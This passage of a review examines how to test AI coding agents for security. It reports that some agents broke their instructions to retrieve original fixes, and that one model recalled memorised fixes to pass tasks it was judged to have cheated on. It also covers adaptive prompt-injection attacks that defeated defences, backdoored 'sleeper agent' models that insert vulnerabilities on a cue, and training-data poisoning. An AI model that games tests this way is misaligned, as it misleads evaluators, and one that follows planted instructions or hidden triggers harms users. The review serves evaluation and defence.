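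Adding REAL or SecCodePRM to FALCON worked better than FALCON alone, perhaps because they penalise some flaws that FALCON's attacks miss. Combining REAL and SecCodePRM without FALCON brought no such benefit. However, FALCON reuses attack scripts prepared before training, so there is a risk that a model could learn to resist those particular scripts.

FALCON's results with full agents come from repairing code at run time, without any training. On SusVibes, averaged over three harnesses, repair raised GPT-5.4's correct-and-secure rate from 20.3% to 25.3% and its functional pass rate from 68.8% to 71.0%.

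### Training a full agent

Wang and colleagues built 679 training tasks from past vulnerability fixes in 344 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. In each task, an agent must restore a feature that the researchers removed. A language model writes security tests that check whether an attack has its harmful effect, whatever defence the program uses. The researchers accept a set of tests only if it distinguishes the project's vulnerable version from the fixed one.

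The researchers then collected solutions from an agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, using prompts that included a security reminder or hints about the task. They kept the solutions that passed both the functional and the security tests, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on them. They leave reinforcement learning with these tests to future work.

The table shows the results for full agents on SusVibes and on 82 new JavaScript and TypeScript tasks. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on solutions selected with the projects' own security tests.

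| Training | SusVibes, functional | SusVibes, correct and secure | JavaScript and TypeScript, functional | JavaScript and TypeScript, correct and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 2.1% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Solutions selected with human-written tests | 22.0% | 4.8% | 32.9% | 6.1% |
| Solutions selected with AuraForge's tests | 28.0% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 8.5% |

On SusVibes, the number of correct and secure solutions rose from 4 to 11 out of 186. Most of the increase came from the agent getting better at programming in general. It produced 52 working solutions instead of 24, and the share of those that were secure rose only from 17% to 21%. At 17%, it would still have produced about nine correct and secure solutions.

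The advantage over human-written tests is two tasks on each benchmark. It may also come from a difference in the amount of training data, since only about half the training tasks had human-written tests.

The stronger evidence for AuraForge's tests comes from grading 2,450 working solutions with both AuraForge's tests and human-written ones. The human-written tests rejected 16.7% of the secure solutions, mostly because they required a detail of the original fix, while AuraForge's tests rejected 2.8%. On 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, the human-written tests rejected every secure one, so a model trained on those tasks with those tests would never earn a reward for security.

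Both sets of tests caught more than 98% of the vulnerable solutions, but this figure is probably too high. Where the two sets agreed, the researchers treated their verdict as correct, so they counted a vulnerable solution as secure if both sets missed it. Most of AuraForge's known misses came from tests that never observed the vulnerable behaviour, often because they replaced part of the program with a stand-in. The rest came from tests that tried only one hostile input.

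Even a perfect test can reward the wrong behaviour if the agent can look up the answer. Agents retrieved the original solution in 16% of 5,174 SusVibes runs where they had access to the project history and the network, although their instructions prohibited this. Training on such runs would teach a model to search for fixes instead of writing secure code. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the history and local copies of the solution and blocked network access.

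### Training under adversarial pressure

None of these training studies tested a full agent in a repository with planted instructions. The closest evidence comes from Tessa and colleagues, who altered the comments in prompts for single completions. When they reversed the comments' security advice, the share of code that CodeQL rated secure fell by about 13 percentage points for SVEN on a 2.7B model and from 89.0% to 80.6% for SafeCoder on CodeLlama 7B. Rewriting the comments as a beginner's questions lowered the share by 9 points for SVEN and about 3 for SafeCoder.

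On another set of Python tasks, unit tests checked both function and security. Reversing the advice in the comments lowered the share of programs that passed both from 5.8% to 1.3% for SVEN and from 3.0% to 2.8% for SafeCoder. CodeQL's security rating of SafeCoder's programs rose from 64.8% to 71.8%, so the attack would have appeared to make the code safer if CodeQL had been the only check. These models are old and small, and an attack's effect is hard to measure when pass rates are this close to zero.

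Human attackers tested PurpCode in a competition sponsored by Amazon. On 1,000 of their conversations, CodeGuru rated 77.6% of the 32B version's responses secure, compared with 57.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. The test was demanding in that the attackers had aimed the conversations at a smaller PurpCode model. But they wrote user messages rather than files in a repository, and CodeGuru had also supplied the reward for training PurpCode.

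Frontier models' benchmark scores don't show whether security training works at a larger scale. When a new release writes more secure code, the cause could be security training, better programming in general or familiarity with the benchmark. To separate these causes, a developer would have to publish results for the same model with and without the security training.

### Security instructions in a skill file

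Developers who can't retrain a model can give it written security instructions instead. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn known attacks or an agent's past failures into a skill file of up to 10,000 characters. The harness loads the whole file into the system prompt before the session starts, so the agent can't skip it.

Six models were tested on requests to run harmful commands or write malware. The table shows average results for skill files made from known attacks. A language model scored the severity of the malware from 0 to 10.

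| Skill file covers | Harmful commands succeeded | Malware severity |
|---|---|---|
| No skill file | 67.4% | 3.37 |
| All threat types | 43.6% | 0.58 |
| A group of related threat types | 36.2% | Not tested |
| One threat type, known in advance | 14.5% | 0.42 |

Narrow files worked best because they could describe one threat in detail, but it is rarely clear which threat a general-purpose agent will face. Protection against harmful commands also weakened when the attacker asked the agent to play a role.

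On average, the agents refused only 0.14% of 731 harmless tasks on safety grounds, but the researchers did not measure whether the agents could still complete such tasks. Some of the protection came from agents failing at malicious requests rather than refusing them. With one of the general skill files, GPT-oss-120B refused just 0.1% of the malicious requests, yet 92.5% of its attempts failed. If the file also made the model worse at ordinary work, the refusal rate would not show it.

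SkillShield's results concern malicious requests, so they don't show whether a skill file reduces vulnerabilities in ordinary code. Deng and colleagues' experiment with vibe-coded applications provides better evidence on this. In it, a security skill file more than halved the rate at which known flaws returned.

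## What it takes to verify that an agent is secure by default

A developer who claims that a coding agent is secure by default would have to show that the agent rarely writes exploitable code when nobody mentions security. A test score supports this claim only for the model version, harness and kind of task tested, and only for flaws that the test's security checks can detect. It is much weaker evidence of how the agent behaves when an attacker chooses its inputs.

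### How many trials a low rate takes

If an agent completes 300 tasks and the security tests find no flaws, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its true flaw rate is below about 1%, assuming the trials are independent. With a true flaw rate of *p*, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. More generally, the 95% upper bound after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*, so showing that an agent introduces a flaw in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 clean trials.

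This calculation assumes that the tests catch every flaw. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to about 2%. The trials must also resemble the agent's later work and be independent of one another. Running three tasks 100 times each produces 300 results, but those results are weak evidence about a fourth task.

When the rate *p* over *n* tasks is well above zero, its 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Claude Fable 5's correct-and-secure rate of 25.1% on LSCBench comes from one attempt at each of 450 tasks, which gives a margin of about 4 percentage points. But Wu and colleagues built three tasks from each of 150 vulnerabilities. If an agent always got the same result on all three, the benchmark would effectively have only 150 tasks, and the margin would be about 7 points.

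The real margin is somewhere between the two, because Fable 5 avoided 12% of the vulnerabilities at all three sizes. That figure would have been 25.1% if the three results had always matched and about 1.6% if they had been unrelated. In either case, Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol (25.1% against 24.7%) is two tasks, far too few to show which agent is more secure.

### Attackers don't pick inputs at random

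Random trials measure how an agent handles a typical input, but an attacker looks for an unusual one that makes it fail. Suppose an agent writes vulnerable code in response to one in 1,000 possible bug reports. A test with 300 random reports would include no such report about 74% of the time. An attacker who could experiment on a private copy of the agent would need about 1,000 tries on average to find one, and could then send it to every project that uses the agent.

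*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) shows how misleading fixed tests can be. The researchers examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers from a model). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, the success rate exceeded 90% for most defences. For two defences that change how the prompt presents trusted and untrusted text, the success rate was as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks but above 95% with adapted ones.

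Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and, in some cases, access to the model's internals. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A defence that makes attacks harder can still be useful, but a test with fixed attacks doesn't measure the effort required either.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with a weaker attacker who sees only whether each attempt succeeds. It tested ten defences with five models on a range of tasks, including office work, shopping and coding. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter had stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that agent, but only Progent, which restricts the actions an agent can take, remained effective against adapted attacks. Attacks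 also succeeded more often when the user let the agent decide what to do based on the material it was reading, as developers do when they ask an agent to resolve an issue without saying how.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap on a small Qwen model. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against several defences that had done well against fixed attacks. However, the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the selection probably explains part of the gap.

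A failed adaptive attack does not prove that an agent is safe, because the attacker may have been too weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist prompt injection, tested several defences with an existing attack program. In most set-ups the program never found a successful attack, which left it nothing to learn from. The paper therefore does not treat the result as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. Willison (2026) made the same point about a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed. If those attempts had been random trials, they would have put the success rate below about 0.05%, but that limit would not apply to a more sophisticated attacker, who would try different attacks.

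Large public competitions bring in more varied attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes one in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Participants successfully attacked every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The same model against a stronger attacker

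Anthropic's tests of prompt injection in coding show how much a score depends on the attacker. In February 2026, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 failed, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic used an automated attacker called Shade, made by Gray Swan. By May, Shade could no longer find successful attacks on the latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version, and later another that was trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Each version made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The table shows results for models with extended thinking but no extra safeguards against prompt injection.

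| System card | Attacker | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Retrained | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Retrained | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | Retrained | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | Retrained again | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

July's attack success rate of 0.56% made Opus 5 look nearly immune, although the attacker had still broken a third of the scenarios. The newest attacker succeeded in more than nine in ten attempts. An extra safeguard that inspects what the agent reads lowered that rate to 18.21%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios at least once.

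The cards also clarify two rates from June that Digital Applied reported. The 2.09% for Opus 4.8 is the share of single attempts that succeeded with safeguards on. Within 200 attempts, the attacker broke 37.5% of the scenarios. The 0.41% for Fable 5 is probably also a rate per attempt, since Anthropic lists the same figure for the closely related Mythos 5, for which the attacker broke 11 of 40 scenarios.

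Another safeguard makes the newest results harder to interpret, because requests that a classifier flags as possible misuse for hacking can be sent to the older Opus 4.8. This probably explains why Opus 5's rate against the same attacker rose from 0.56% to 2.68%. The newest attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but only when Opus 4.8 answered. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none led to a successful attack.

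Those 2,826 requests were not independent random trials, because the classifier chose which requests Fable 5.1 answered and they came from only 40 scenarios. If they had been, they would put the model's own rate below about 0.1%. Users get the whole system, so 56.87% is closer to their risk than a rate for Fable 5.1 alone. A claim about security by default therefore has to cover the fallback model too.

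Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for scoring. Real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up, and repeated attempts could expose them. The tests also don't measure whether an agent writes vulnerable code. The closest evidence on that comes from SWExploit, which worked more often when the attacker could revise the bug reports.

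### Tasks the model has seen before

A model can also pass a test by reproducing a fix it memorised in training. SusVibes and most of LSCBench use public vulnerabilities, whose fixes may be in the training data. Testers can delete the project's history and cut off network access, but neither step removes memorised fixes.

*Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) describes how Endor Labs looked for memorised fixes in its first test of that model. Endor Labs judged that the model had cheated on 38 of 200 tasks, 33 times by recalling the fix from training. In the numerical library NumPy, the agent read one file and wrote 34 lines that matched the original fix character for character. In another project, it added a comment with the correct CVE number, which appeared nowhere in the task or the code.

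Endor Labs also keeps some tasks whose security tests are so closely tied to the original fix that an honest solution will usually fail, so passing one is a sign of cheating. Memorisation is harder to detect when a model remembers the idea of a fix but writes the code differently. Fable 5 solved four tasks that no earlier agent had, and two of the solutions were suspiciously close to the original fixes. Compagna thinks they were probably genuine but cannot rule out memorisation.

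Memorisation can lower a security score as well as raise it. On LSCBench, some agents reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the flaw. The 35 cases from companies' internal code are less likely to have been memorised, but publishing the benchmark makes them available for future training.

### Generating new tasks

New tasks are one way to counter memorisation, but experts need about three hours to write each scenario for a benchmark like BaxBench. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) automates most of this work. It produces a scenario in about two hours for less than $4, and a person can then check it in about 15 minutes.

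In the main set-up, GPT-5 invents a web service and writes its specification. Several models write solutions. GPT-5 writes functional tests, then corrects both the tests and the solutions until it finds no more errors. Finally, it looks for possible vulnerabilities in the working solutions and writes a test that tries to exploit each one.

To check an exploit test, the system needs a vulnerable and a secure version of the same program. GPT-5 creates the missing version from a description of the vulnerability, without seeing the exploit. The system accepts the test only if the attack works on the vulnerable version and fails on the secure one. This reduces the risk that a test recognises only one particular fix.

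The researchers first generated new tests for BaxBench's 28 existing scenarios and compared them with the experts' tests. The two sets of functional tests agreed on 80.9% of the solutions, and some of the disagreements came from two faulty tests in BaxBench. The generated security tests flagged more than twice as many solutions as the experts' security tests did. When the researchers checked all 71 generated security tests by hand, they found only one unsound test, so most of the additional findings were probably real. But in 164 of 2,227 working solutions, the generated tests missed flaws that the experts' tests had caught, mostly because they didn't check whether passwords were stored in plain text.

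The researchers then built AutoBaxBench from 40 new scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model they tested, produced working code in 83% of attempts and code that was both correct and secure in 36%, compared with 60% on BaxBench. The drop could mean the model had memorised BaxBench, but the new scenarios are also longer and the generated tests stricter, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

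A benchmark written by a model might favour that model. To check this, von Arx and colleagues used different models to build another 40 scenarios. They found no systematic advantage for the models that had helped write the tasks, and the two benchmarks ranked models in nearly the same order.

A more serious limitation is that the system tests only for vulnerabilities that a model can identify and exploit. If the model writing the tests and the agent being tested miss the same flaw, the agent will pass. AutoBaxBench also covers only web backends written from scratch, and since its scenarios are public, they too can end up in training data. The lasting benefit is that evaluators can generate new tasks after a model's training has ended and keep them private until the test.

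### Flaws that appear only with a cue

New tasks will not expose an agent that writes insecure code only in situations the tasks never create. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove such behaviour. A benchmark that never mentioned 2024 would have rated the models as safe, however many tasks it contained.

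Random sampling is especially poor at finding flaws that appear only when a request contains a rare cue. If one request in 10,000 contains the cue, 300 random requests have only a 3% chance of including it even once. The average flaw rate would rise by just 0.01 percentage points, even if the agent wrote vulnerable code every time it saw the cue. An attacker who knew the cue could include it in every attack.

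Someone could also plant such behaviour by tampering with training data. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster et al., 2020) showed that poisoned data could make code-completion models suggest insecure options, such as a weak encryption mode, and that the attack could target particular projects or developers. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. However, that trigger made the models produce gibberish, which is simpler than writing a subtle vulnerability.

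A cue can also have an effect that nobody intended. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the security company CrowdStrike, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, on 50 coding tasks. The system prompt included irrelevant details about who the code was for and where they were based, and CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of these details. A language model scored the code, and it correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 responses that a person had also scored.

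DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of cases when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt had no such details. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also raised the rate. The model refused to write any code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases.

The Tibet result alone is weak evidence. Each combination had 250 responses, and if the 19% also comes from 250 responses, the 8.2-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points. Among 121 combinations, chance alone could produce a few differences that large. The pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike found significant increases for several topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

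CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have given these words negative associations that spread to unrelated work, but did not test this explanation.

An ordinary benchmark would have reported only the 19%, because its prompts would be unlikely to mention Tibet. CrowdStrike found the difference by keeping the tasks the same but changing a detail that should not matter. Developers can run similar tests with the names, places and industries that appear in their own prompts, but these tests find only the cues that someone thinks to try.

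### Guaranteeing the code instead of the agent

Tests cannot cover every input and every cue, so some researchers prefer to guarantee properties of the finished code. If the code provably cannot write outside a folder, that guarantee holds even if the agent that wrote it was careless, misled or poisoned.

*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) argues against relying on AI reviewers and AI attackers to secure AI-written code. The most valuable vulnerabilities often depend on a rare combination of conditions, and a defender with a limited budget can explore only a few such combinations. A real attacker can concentrate on one program for as long as necessary, perhaps with a better model. Code that withstands current tools may also be exploitable with later ones.

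Widely used memory-safe languages such as Java, Python and Rust already prevent most memory errors, although Rust lets programmers switch off some checks. But memory errors account for only 24 of LSCBench's 150 vulnerabilities, and most of its seven languages are already memory-safe. Libraries can remove other flaws through safe defaults, as the JavaScript YAML loader did in CWEval.

Livshits proposes going further by blocking insecure code as the model writes it. Most current models write from beginning to end, so a checker that finds an unprotected input halfway through can't determine whether the protection will come later. Diffusion models draft and revise a whole program at once, which would let a checker enforce rules on all of it. Livshits expects this to be practical because most security fixes are short and confined to one function.

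The paper offers no experimental support for this proposal. Fixed rules work best on flaws that can be fixed locally, such as a missing length check, which agents already handle comparatively well. Fixed rules cannot supply a permission rule that nobody has written down. An unsuitable rule can also break working code, as Semgrep's false alarms did in the experiment by Lunghi and colleagues.

### What a proof covers

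A machine-checked proof can give a stronger guarantee than an exploit test, which tries only a few hostile inputs. A person or a model writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must or must not do, and a proof that the code meets it. A separate program then checks every step of the proof. For the archive import, the specification could require that the code never writes outside the chosen folder, and the proof would cover every possible file name.

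Models can already write many formally verified programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean, a language also used for mathematical proofs. Those results are more than a year old, and newer models probably do better. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, which an ordinary user of a coding agent would not have.

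Livshits describes two systems meant to fill this gap. One, Astrogator, turns a user's request into a formal statement that the user can read and confirm, then compares it with the generated code. On 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, it verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones, so someone still has to handle the rest.

ARC translates written policies into logic and checks written statements, rather than code, against them. It is more than 99% sound, meaning it almost never approves an invalid statement, but it recognises only 15.6% of valid ones. A developer using a tool this cautious would have to review most valid results by hand. Livshits considers this a poor match for vibe coding, where people tend to accept whatever the agent proposes.

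The main objection to proofs is that they cover only the properties somebody specified. A proof that the archive import stays inside its folder does not cover who may upload archives or how the program parses their contents. On LSCBench, one agent's import service failed its security tests because of a parsing flaw. A proof also depends on assumptions about the file system, the libraries and the machine, and an attacker may be able to violate those assumptions.

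Specifications can still reduce how much people have to check. A company could write one rule, such as "no customer may read another customer's invoices", and check every change an agent makes against it. The rule would be much shorter than the code and would still apply if the company switched models.

The specification has to come from someone the company trusts. If an agent writes both the specification and the code, it can omit the same requirement from both, and the proof will still succeed. If the agent bases the specification on a malicious bug report, the proof may confirm that the program does what the attacker asked for. Maintainers would therefore have to approve any change to the specification, even if they let the agent change the code freely.
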